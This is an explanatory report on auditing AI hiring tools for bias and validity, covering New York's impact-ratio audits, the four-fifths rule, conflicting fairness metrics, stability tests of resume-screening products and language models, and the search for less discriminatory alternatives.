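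In four of the twenty cases, a group passed at one cut-off and failed at the other. In three of these, the group passed at the median but failed at the company's real cut-off. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off. Another of the three was close to a tie, with Black candidates at 0.80 and 0.79. In the fourth case, Asian candidates fell just short of 0.8 at the median but had a ratio of 0.91 at the real cut-off. The researchers had expected little difference between the two methods, because a cut-off of 50 is in the middle of the scale. The difference could be much larger for an employer who accepts only the highest scorers.

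The city's first draft used a worse method, dividing each group's average score by the highest group's average. Filippi and colleagues found that this consistently understated bias. In the model just described, Black candidates had a ratio of 0.84 by average score, 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the real cut-off. A ratio of averages also depends on where the scale starts. Averages of 40 and 50 give a ratio of 0.80, but if the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio rises to 0.93 without changing anyone's rank.

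### Measuring more than one cut-off

If the employer uses a fixed cut-off, the auditor can calculate the impact ratio at that cut-off, which Filippi and colleagues also recommend. This is harder when a vendor sells the same tool to many employers with different cut-offs, or when recruiters use the scores without any cut-off.

For those cases, the authors suggest calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio if the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of all applicants. New York's scoring method gives R(0.5), and an employer who interviews the top 5% needs R(0.95). The authors combine all these ratios in two ways:

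AucDI = ∫₀¹ R(p) π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫₀¹ 1[R(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

The weight π(p) is how likely the employer is to reject that share of applicants. AucDI is the average impact ratio across cut-offs. In PfDI, the expression in square brackets is 1 when the group passes the four-fifths rule and 0 when it fails, so PfDI is the probability that the group passes at a randomly chosen cut-off. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the paper provisionally treats values below 0.8 as a warning.

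They gave every cut-off equal weight, although they note that better weights could greatly improve the results. Equal weights can hide the problem the measures are meant to reveal, because cut-offs that don't matter to anyone pull the average up. For candidates of two or more races in the model above, AucDI was 0.83, which passes, although the group had failed at the company's real cut-off. PfDI was 0.65 and did flag the group. In the invented example where men's scores are more spread out, the women's AucDI would be about 0.89, even though women are only half as likely as men to get an interview.

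An auditor who knows which cut-offs employers use can put all the weight on those, but AucDI is then little more than an average of a few ordinary impact ratios. Publishing R(p) as a graph with those cut-offs marked would be clearer. Filippi and colleagues themselves favour reporting several measures. They also point out that when recruiters read down a ranked list, as they sometimes do, the hundredth candidate has almost no chance even without a formal cut-off, so an auditor should measure who appears near the top.

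### The case for and against the four-fifths rule

Federal agencies are abandoning the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In its regulatory agenda, the EEOC projected final action to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, the National Law Review reports.

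The four-fifths rule will probably remain a convention because it is simple and familiar. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but the BNH.AI auditors warn employers that regulators and other readers may judge published ratios by it anyway. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, also reports impact ratios relative to the highest-rated group, and measures whether changing a name changes the decision or the score.

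The ratio is also practical because it can be calculated without "true labels", meaning records of which applicants were actually suitable. Employers seldom have such records for people they rejected. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino find New York's choice of the ratio understandable for this reason.

But a fixed ratio allows much larger gaps between groups when selection rates are high than when they are low. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, illustrated this in another 2022 comment to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail the rule, though they are only half a percentage point apart, while rates of 76% and 95% pass. In the second case, the tool rejects 24% of one group and 5% of the other, so members of the first group are nearly five times as likely to be rejected. A tool that accepts at least 80% of every group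 always passes, no matter how unevenly its rejections are spread across groups.

The Office of Legal Counsel objects that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had acted illegally, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. An employer who kept adjusting a cut-off until every racial group reached 0.8 might face a similar claim. The objection is stronger against using 0.8 as a pass mark than against publishing the ratio, since an employer can respond to a low ratio by checking whether the tool's criteria are relevant to the job.

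Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who have automated New York audits, list other shortcomings. The ratio covers only the tool's output, so it cannot reveal bias in who applied or in what interviewers did afterwards. The city doesn't say how recent the data must be or where it must come from. They suspect from the population breakdowns in some published audits that the data was not from New York, and they recommend using only the past twelve months of hiring relevant to the city. Because auditors depend on the audited company to supply honest data, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also propose that regulators rerun a small random sample of audits in full. Eticas sells both a basic New York audit and a more extensive one, so it has a commercial reason to call the basic version inadequate, but these gaps are clear from the rules themselves.

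The two authors' broadest criticism is that equal ratios don't establish that a tool is fair, because the ratios don't account for applicants' qualifications. This omission can also make a sound tool look biased. O'Sullivan imagines a job for which all the women who apply are highly qualified and none of the men are. A tool that judged the applicants perfectly would give the men an impact ratio of zero, and an auditor who had only the selection rates could not distinguish it from a tool that rejects men because of their sex.

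## Which other fairness metrics are available, and why do they conflict?

Several other metrics take applicants' qualifications into account, but they often contradict the impact ratio and each other.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the rest, regardless of group:

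| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 40 | 24 |
| Qualified, rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Unqualified, selected | 10 | 14 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 40 | 56 |
| Total selected | 50 | 38 |

Whether this tool looks fair depends on which of these numbers an auditor compares.

### How the metrics work

In the formulas below, P(selected | A) is the share of group A that the tool selects, and P(selected | qualified, A) is the share of group A's qualified members that it selects.

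Statistical parity requires equal selection rates:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

In this example, the tool selects 38% of applicants from group B and 50% from the other group, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. The impact ratio, 38% divided by 50%, is 0.76, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An applicant from group B would learn from these figures that her group is selected less often, but not why.

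*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that a tool can achieve statistical parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If it selected 40 qualified people from group A and 40 people at random from group B, the impact ratio would be 1, even though only about 12 of the 40 from group B would be qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would look worse, as in O'Sullivan's example, because it would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.60.

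Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity instead, which compares only qualified people:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

Both rates are 80%, so the tool passes. A qualified applicant would learn that her chances don't depend on her group, and the employer would learn that the tool doesn't overlook a larger share of good candidates in one group than in the other.

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for unqualified people:

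P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

The tool passes this too, at 20% for both groups. It could meet equal opportunity even if it let through half of group A's unqualified applicants and none of group B's. Equalized odds would show applicants whether one group benefits more from the tool's mistakes, and show the employer which mistakes waste interviews.

Predictive parity starts from the people the tool selected:

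P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

In group A, 40 of the 50 people selected are qualified, or 80%. In group B, 24 of 38 are, or 63%, so the tool fails predictive parity, which requires these shares to be equal. An employer can use the shares to judge how far to trust a recommendation. The equivalent for scores is calibration, which requires people with the same score to be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A recruiter who noticed the gap in the example might start to discount recommendations of people from group B.

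Conditional demographic disparity compares people who share some characteristic R, such as a degree. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, say that a disparity exists if a group makes up more of the rejected people with that characteristic than of the selected people with it:

P(B | rejected, R) > P(B | selected, R)

With no condition, group B makes up 55% of the people rejected in the example and 43% of those selected. If R is "qualified", only qualified applicants are counted, and group B makes up 37.5% of both the rejected and the selected, so the disparity disappears.

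A well-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. In the six departments that Wachter and colleagues examine, women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones. But women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Conditioning on department changes women's shares to 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted.

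With this metric, an applicant can see whether people with similar credentials did equally well, and an employer can see whether a particular requirement explains a gap. It can also hide discrimination if the requirement is unjustified. An auditor who compared only the Duke Power applicants who had a high school education might have found no disparity, although that requirement helped exclude black applicants.

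None of these metrics considers the order in which a recruiter sees people. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measure this by giving each position j on a list a weight that falls with distance from the top:

exposure of a group = average of 1 ÷ log₂(1 + j) over its members

In Singh and Joachims' example, an employer sees three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, followed by three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women get 45% less exposure, although their average score is only about 4% lower. (The paper gives the difference as 30%, which is close to the absolute gap of 0.32.) An auditor could require equal exposure or exposure in proportion to merit, and this ranking fails both tests. Singh and Joachims propose varying the order so that people with nearly equal scores share the top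 places.

Suppose the tool in the main example lists its 88 selected applicants with everyone from group A first. Average exposure would be 0.26 for group A and 0.16 for group B. Being selected would help an applicant from group B less, and it would not help her at all if the recruiter stopped after 50 names. The result depends on the weights, so an employer should ideally base them on how far down the list its recruiters read.

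### Why the metrics conflict

The tool treats qualified people in both groups alike, and unqualified people too, but it still fails statistical parity and predictive parity. This follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Then:

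selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool is as likely to select unqualified people as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the corresponding formula for predictive parity. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified:

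FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

The first factor, p ÷ (1 − p), is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so if PPV and TPR are equal across groups, FPR has to differ. To give both groups a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 80%, the tool would have to select only 6 of group B's 70 unqualified applicants, instead of 14.

The table shows what happens when the tool is changed to satisfy one metric or another. Each pair of figures gives group A first.

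| Tool | People selected | Impact ratio | Share of qualified selected | Share of unqualified selected | Share of selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50, 38 | 0.76 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 63% |
| Changed for predictive parity | 50, 30 | 0.60 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 9% | 80%, 80% |
| Changed for statistical parity (best case) | 50, 50 | 1.00 | 80%, 100% | 20%, 29% | 80%, 60% |
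| Perfect | 50, 30 | 0.60 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

Achieving predictive parity lowers the impact ratio. If statistical parity requires selecting 50 people from a group with only 30 qualified members, at least 20 of those selected will be unqualified.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. A score can be calibrated in each group while giving qualified people the same average score in both groups, and likewise unqualified people, only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. It can come close to meeting all these conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing the software with recruiters would not avoid the conflict.

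Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so both statements could be true. Researchers had found similar conflicts in educational and employment tests by the 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

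Their own paper shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of three conditions: equal score distributions, equal error rates at every cut-off, and scores that mean the same in both groups. They also prove that passing any finite list of such tests cannot certify a tool as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further test will detect the difference. This second result depends on a very strict idea of fairness. An auditor need not treat every difference between groups as unfair, because applicants may differ in ways that don't matter to anyone, such as the fonts they use.

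*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes partly avoiding the conflict by requiring calibration of the scores but equal error rates only for the final decisions. By Chouldechova's formula, the decisions would still fail predictive parity if base rates differed between groups.

An auditor usually has to choose between fairness metrics, and the choice can depend on what happens after the screening. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that when a screening test leads to a second look, the priority may be to wrongly reject the same share of qualified people in each group. This metric is called equal opportunity, and it seems sensible for a tool that decides who gets an interview, because a qualified person whom the tool rejects has no chance of the job, while interviewing an unqualified person takes the employer only an hour or so.

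### The problem of knowing who was qualified

Equal opportunity is much harder to measure than statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues assume that the auditor has data on true outcomes, but an employer sees only how well the people it hired perform.

Suppose the employer in the example hired all 88 people the tool selected and later found that 40 from group A and 24 from group B did the job well. It could then calculate predictive parity but not equal opportunity, because it would not know how many of the 62 people the tool rejected from group B were qualified. If 6 were, the tool selected 80% of group B's qualified applicants, and if 24 were, it selected only half, but the employer's records would be the same in both cases.

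In practice the employer would know even less, because it would interview the 88 and hire only a few. Those few would not be typical of the people the tool selected, so even the predictive parity figures would be unreliable.

Auditors could instead judge from the applications who was qualified. He, Baranowska and colleagues (*Co-designing for Compliance*, 2026) considered this while building a fairness monitor with InfoJobs, a European job platform with more than 10 million candidates. They concluded that labelling candidates by hand was not feasible at that scale. The alternative was to use an algorithm's matching scores to stand in for qualifications, which might introduce bias into the definition of "qualified". If the scores came from the tool under audit, the test would be close to circular. Qualified people whom the tool underrated would count as unqualified, so the auditor would miss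 these mistakes.

Performance ratings may also be biased. Suppose that 50 people in each group could do the job well, but managers would underrate 20 of those in group B. Managers would then rate only 30 people in group B as qualified, as in the original example. A tool that learned from such ratings might select 24 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70, including about 4 of the 20 whom managers underrate. According to the ratings, the tool selects 80% of the qualified people in both groups, but it actually selects 80% of those who could do the job well in group A and 56% in group B.

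An equal opportunity test would not detect this discrimination. The impact ratio does not depend on the ratings, so its value of 0.76 would at least signal a problem. But in the original example, a tool that treated equally qualified people alike also had a ratio of 0.76. An auditor who had only the selections and the ratings could not tell the two situations apart, and would need independent evidence of whether the ratings were fair.

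Conditional demographic disparity avoids part of the problem, because the auditor can use facts in the application, such as a licence or years of experience. If R is "qualified", the metric amounts to equal opportunity. But in practice the auditor judges qualification by credentials instead of later performance, and credentials may be a poor guide to who would do the job well.

### Who favours which metric

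Kaya and Bogers studied what people involved in hiring want from a fairness metric in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). They interviewed 40 people through Jobindex, which owns Denmark's largest job portal. The interviewees were ten Jobindex recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five employers. Jobindex's software suggests candidates from a database of more than 160,000 CVs, and its recruiters decide whom to contact.

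Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewees first explained what fairness in hiring meant to them. They then discussed invented cases, such as a search for an IT manager in which all the top results were men, and described unfairness they had experienced or seen. Finally, they suggested how to judge the fairness of a list of 20 qualified candidates. The researchers grouped the answers by theme and matched the themes to published metrics.

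Most interviewees began with individual fairness, the idea that equally qualified people should have the same chance regardless of age, sex or origin. When they had to evaluate a list, they started comparing groups.

| What interviewees wanted | Who raised it | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlist that reflects the available candidates | People in all four groups | Conditional demographic parity, the absence of conditional disparity |
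| Attention to candidates lower on the list | Mainly recruiters | Skew, which compares a group's share of a ranked list with its share of the pool |
| A varied shortlist | Four of the nine job seekers and some employers | Diversity across categories such as age and sex |
| A chance for more of the pool | One Jobindex employee | Coverage, the share of job seekers whom the system recommends |
| Equal service for small companies | Mainly Jobindex sales staff | Average number of candidates contacted per company |

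One recruiter said that 18 women on a list of 20 would be a problem if the pool was half women. A job seeker pointed out that a nursing shortlist with equal numbers of men and women would over-represent men. Only one person fully supported equal quotas. One recruiter, discussing ranking, admitted to getting distracted at around the twentieth CV.

Three job seekers mainly wanted feedback from employers, and one of them wanted to know why he had been rejected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes, however, that group metrics describe populations and cannot explain a single decision.

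The study helps show what people may care about, but not how common each view is. Seven of the nine job seekers were men, few employers agreed to take part, and everyone came through Jobindex, where Kaya works. The researchers also inferred the metrics from the interviewees' answers instead of having the interviewees choose them.

Their follow-up, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), shows how hard the most popular idea is to apply. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs using conditional demographic parity, but their main results used everyone with a CV online as the comparison pool, qualified or not, which makes the metric much the same as statistical parity. Women's selection rate was 0.70 of men's among the software's top suggestions, 0.81 among people recruiters contacted without looking at the suggestions, and 0.85 among people they contacted after looking. Recruiters chose when to look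 at the suggestions, so different kinds of jobs may explain some of the difference. Jobindex also didn't know whom employers hired.

New York's lawmakers and regulators chose selection rates. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment, where a law or policy may call for equal rates, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Hardt and colleagues prefer equal opportunity and equalized odds because a perfectly accurate tool always satisfies both, which gives developers a reason to collect better information about groups for whom their tools predict poorly.

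Chouldechova writes that specialists in educational and psychological testing widely accept calibration as a standard. It also suits vendors, who can tell customers that a score means the same thing for every applicant, much as Northpointe did. Wachter and colleagues want European courts to use conditional demographic disparity as basic statistical evidence. Judges would decide which conditions are legitimate and how large a gap is acceptable. For hiring tools, He and colleagues recommend several metrics covering who applies, what the tool recommends and whom employers hire. They warn that a good result on any metric doesn't settle whether a practice is legal.

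Companies can exploit this disagreement. In the main example, a vendor could truthfully advertise equal error rates while a critic truthfully reported an impact ratio of 0.76. Conflicts can also arise by accident when an employer combines software from several vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes a résumé parser that ignores protected traits, a ranking algorithm designed for statistical parity and a cut-off that satisfies the four-fifths rule. Each part may pass its own test while the combination discriminates. Sharma and Molamohammadi want vendors to disclose which definition of fairness they used for each part, and auditors to test the whole system.

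## Should an audit also test whether the tool works?

A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would do very well in a New York bias audit. If enough people applied, about half of every group would move forward and every impact ratio would be close to 1. But a qualified applicant would have no better chance than an unqualified one, so the program would be of no use to the employer.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) found a real product with much the same problem. Webster gave invented résumés to the free versions of eight AI products and asked for ratings out of 100. For a job as an HR manager, the fast version of Grok gave 92 to an HR manager, 92 to someone who ran a call-centre team at a bank, and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83, 61 and 24. Webster also tried names that suggested different races and sexes. When the HR and finance managers applied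 for jobs in their own fields, Grok's average ratings were the same under every name, so on those two résumés it looked like the least biased of the 13 model versions in the study.

These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones probably do better, but selection rates alone would not reveal whether they do.

### How employers show that a test is valid

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question to ask of any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Psychologists call this validity, the degree to which a tool's scores measure or predict performance in the job. The federal Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence for it: content, criterion-related and construct validity (Code of Federal Regulations, *General standards for validity studies*, 2008).

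Content evidence shows that a test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Criterion-related evidence shows that people with higher scores do the job better. Construct evidence shows that the test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters in the job. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for construct validity studies* warns that gathering construct evidence is "extensive and arduous".

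Content evidence can support a tool that asks programmers to write code, but the vendor of a tool that infers personality from a résumé needs one of the other kinds of evidence. Pymetrics trained its models to distinguish a client's current employees from random people, which doesn't by itself show that high scorers do the job better.

Criterion-related evidence usually takes the form of a validity coefficient, the correlation r between scores and some measure of performance, such as supervisors' ratings. A coefficient of 0 means the scores predict nothing, and 1 means they predict perfectly. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and the employer accepts the top-scoring half of applicants, then:

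share of accepted applicants who would perform above the median = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

If the correlation between a tool's scores and job performance is 0.3, about 60% of the applicants who score above the median will also perform above the median, against 50% for a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 67%. A tool with a correlation of 0.3 is useful to an employer who hires many people, but an employer who used it to reject the lower-scoring half would still turn away about 40% of the people who would have performed above the median.

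Employers find it hard to measure how well a tool's scores predict job performance using only the people they hired. If an employer hired the top-scoring 10% of applicants, a true correlation of 0.3 between scores and performance would shrink to about 0.13 among those hired, because their scores would all be similar. The employer would need performance data on roughly 480 hires for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with about 85 people if it could observe the performance of a random sample of all applicants.

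An audit could borrow a coefficient from published research, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cautions against treating such figures as constants, because recent corrections have changed them. The review also cites the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's recommendation that AI-based tests face the same scrutiny as traditional ones.

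Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, developed a test that needs no hiring records. They took real job advertisements, generated a résumé that met each one's requirements, and then added or removed one, two or three qualifications. A valid screener should always prefer the better-qualified version. When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87–93% of pairs and GPT-5 in 83–90%, but Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44–50%. When they differed by three, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. Most models' errors were failures to choose either candidate. On real résumés from Reddit, accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points.

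Castleman and colleagues call this "criterion validity", but they use the term differently from personnel psychologists. Their criterion is the list of qualifications in the advertisement, so a model could get every pair right and still pick poor employees if the advertisement listed the wrong ones. The test is better for identifying a bad tool than for confirming that a tool is good. An outsider can also run it in advance.

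### When a tool works better for one group

A tool may predict performance well for one group and badly for another, which psychologists call differential validity. Suppose the correlation between scores and job performance is 0.5 for men and 0.1 for women. If the employer accepts the top-scoring half of each group, the impact ratio is 1. But 67% of the accepted men would perform above the median for men, while only 53% of the accepted women would perform above the median for women, little better than the 50% expected from random selection.

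Hilliard and colleagues describe a related problem, predictive bias, in which one regression line (the formula that turns a score into predicted performance) does not fit every group. If women who score 60 later earn average ratings of 4.0 and men with the same score earn 3.5, a single line for both groups will underpredict the women's ratings. An auditor can check for both problems by fitting a separate line to each group, if the employer has hired enough people from each and managers rated them fairly.

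### Does the same person get the same score?

A tool cannot be valid unless it is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. Outsiders can test reliability fairly cheaply. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues spent about $3,000 on subscriptions to two products, Crystal and Humantic AI. Both infer personality traits such as "dominance" and "steadiness" from a résumé or LinkedIn profile, and employers can use the results to rank candidates.

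The researchers collected material from 94 graduate students, changed one thing at a time, and calculated the correlation between the old and new scores for each trait. They required at least 0.90, a conventional minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. These are the ranges across traits:

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
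| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile scored 7–10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal's steadiness score for some students jumped from around 30 to around 60 when the researchers submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and for others it fell from around 60 to around 30. The worst result, for Humantic AI's use of LinkedIn profiles, comes from only 27 students, whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. Some of the change in scores over several months may be legitimate, because people update their profiles, but adults' personalities rarely change that fast.

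The researchers also found why a LinkedIn link affected Humantic AI's scores so much. When a document contained both a link and an email address, the product permanently associated the two. A page containing only that email address then received the LinkedIn profile's personality scores.

Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. They did not test the products' "job fit" scores or look at who got hired, and all their volunteers were technical students at one university.

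The products may have changed since 2021, and researchers have more recently tested language models instead. Webster submitted the same résumés three times and measured consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ten of the 13 model versions scored at least 0.75. Grok's fast version scored 0.08 although its ratings hardly varied, because so little of the variation reflected real differences between résumés. A tool that gives every applicant 92 is stable but doesn't help an employer choose between them. The choice of model also matters, since three language models in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reached differing verdicts on 39% of résumés.

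*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports the newest test. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's skills and experience in five ways, including bullet points, paragraphs, AI-polished prose and the jumbled layout that software can produce when it extracts text from a file. Six small open models scored every version separately. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs. But when they changed the presentation of both résumés in a pair, its ranking of the two candidates changed 30% of the time. For the other models, the figure was between 29% and 46%.

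Not all of these changes are mistakes. In about a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally strong, and a shift from a tie to a slight preference counted as a change. These models are also much weaker than the best now available. Still, an employer can run small open models cheaply on its own computers, and New York's audit would not reveal this problem.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

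If a tool is valid but disadvantages a group, an auditor can check whether an alternative would work equally well with a smaller gap between groups. An applicant can win a Title VII case on the basis of such an alternative.

To look for a less discriminatory version of the model, the auditor first chooses a measure of accuracy, such as the validity coefficient. The developer then trains many versions with different inputs, weights or training samples. The auditor compares their accuracy and impact ratios on applicants whose data were not used in training, then tests the most promising version on another such group, because one of several hundred models may look good by luck.

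Suppose a tool combines two uncorrelated tests, each with a coefficient of 0.3. Group B averages half a standard deviation below group A on the first test and the same on the second. The employer sets the cut-off so that half of group A passes.

| Weight on first and second test | Validity coefficient within each group | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
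| 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

An employer using the first version could switch to the third without losing accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives almost always exist, because many different models can perform equally well on the same task. The paper proposes a legal duty to search for them and argues that developers are best placed to do so, since they already try out many versions when they build a model.

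If the employer starts with the second version, the right choice is less clear. The third is slightly less accurate, and someone has to decide whether 0.40 is close enough to 0.42. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that no purely quantitative definition can settle this, so the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on the search, but consider them weak.

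Some ways of narrowing a gap are illegal. Hilliard and colleagues point out that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits changing scores according to an applicant's group. Every version in the table applies the same formula to everyone, but the Office of Legal Counsel would probably object to choosing a formula because of its racial results.

According to the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the applicant must produce evidence of an equally effective alternative. An applicant who has never seen the model or its training data could hardly produce such evidence.

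### Disabled and older applicants

New York's audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An auditor could add age fairly easily if employers or vendors kept birth dates, but would have to choose the age bands carefully. Suppose a tool accepts half of all applicants up to 60 and nobody older. If 10 of the 100 applicants over 40 are also over 60, then 45% of the over-40s are accepted, and their impact ratio of 0.90 hides the fact that the tool rejects everyone over 60. Hilliard and colleagues cite evidence that older people are less confident with technology and behave more formally in video interviews, so a tool might give them lower scores for reasons unrelated to the job.

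Disability bias is much harder to measure with selection rates. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, and many people would not disclose one anyway. Federal contractors used to invite applicants to identify themselves as disabled on a standard form, but the government told them to stop using it by September 21, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*.

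Even complete records would not solve the problem, because a tool that is harmless to a deaf applicant may be unusable for a blind one. A combined rate for all disabled applicants can hide this difference, and separate rates for each disability are based on very few people. If a tool normally accepts 40% of applicants and rejects all five who are blind, chance alone would produce that result about 8% of the time. Applicants who abandon an inaccessible test or ask for a different one may also be left out of the calculation because they never receive a score.

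Auditors can use experiments instead. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) describes one in which researchers gave ChatGPT two versions of a résumé, only one of which included a leadership award, a scholarship and a presentation related to disability. ChatGPT usually preferred the version without these achievements, and the size of the bias depended on the disability. Auditors can also have disabled people try the tool and count how many applicants drop out or request an alternative. For a timed game, they should ask whether the job requires speed. If it doesn't, a low score may only show that the applicant was using a screen reader.

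### Cost, trade secrets and whose job it is

One reasonable defence of New York's narrower audit is that it is meant to find discrimination, and choosing applicants by coin toss doesn't discriminate. However, readers may take a good result as evidence that the tool treats applicants sensibly.

Cost is a stronger objection. Hilliard and colleagues note that even a basic audit could cost an employer more than the city's fines. A full validity study would need hundreds of hires and months of performance data, which a small firm will never have. But an auditor can submit a résumé twice, change its file format or send in an obviously unsuitable candidate without any of that data.

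Vendors also worry about trade secrets. New York State's bill S7623, introduced in 2023, would require auditors to examine a tool's validity, training data and accessibility, but Hilliard and colleagues found no protection in it for confidential information. They suggest following the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires auditors to observe professional secrecy. Stability tests avoid this problem because auditors can run them with an ordinary customer's access, as Rhea and colleagues did.

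The remaining objection is that validation is the employer's job. The Uniform Guidelines assign it to employers with good reason, because a test that is valid for accountants may be useless for nurses, and a vendor's audit cannot cover every job. But employers have this duty only when a tool has adverse impact, so an employer whose tool selected people at random would never have to check whether it works.

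Employers have a commercial reason to check whether their tools work, but it may not be enough. Webster cites a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of executives and senior HR leaders believed their own applicant-tracking software was filtering out qualified people. As a reasonable compromise, outside auditors could run the cheap tests and report whether the employer has any evidence that the tool is valid for the job, leaving the full study to the employer.

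## How do auditors carry out an audit?

No law on hiring tools sets out the steps of an audit, so auditors have mostly devised their own. Some read a vendor's code and test its models. Others interview people and read the vendor's documents.

### The formal procedure

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure modelled on financial auditing. They all work for BABL AI, which has used the procedure for New York bias audits since 2022. The auditor checks the tool against a published list of criteria, each specific enough that the auditor can judge from the evidence whether the audited company meets it.

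The auditor starts by using interviews or a questionnaire to find out what the tool does and what the audit should cover. If a product combines several programs, the company must say which of them it counts as the tool. It must also list the settings that customers can change, because an audit of the default settings may reveal little about how the tool works for an employer that uses different ones. The auditor and the company also need a contract that settles payment, access, confidentiality and the right to publish.

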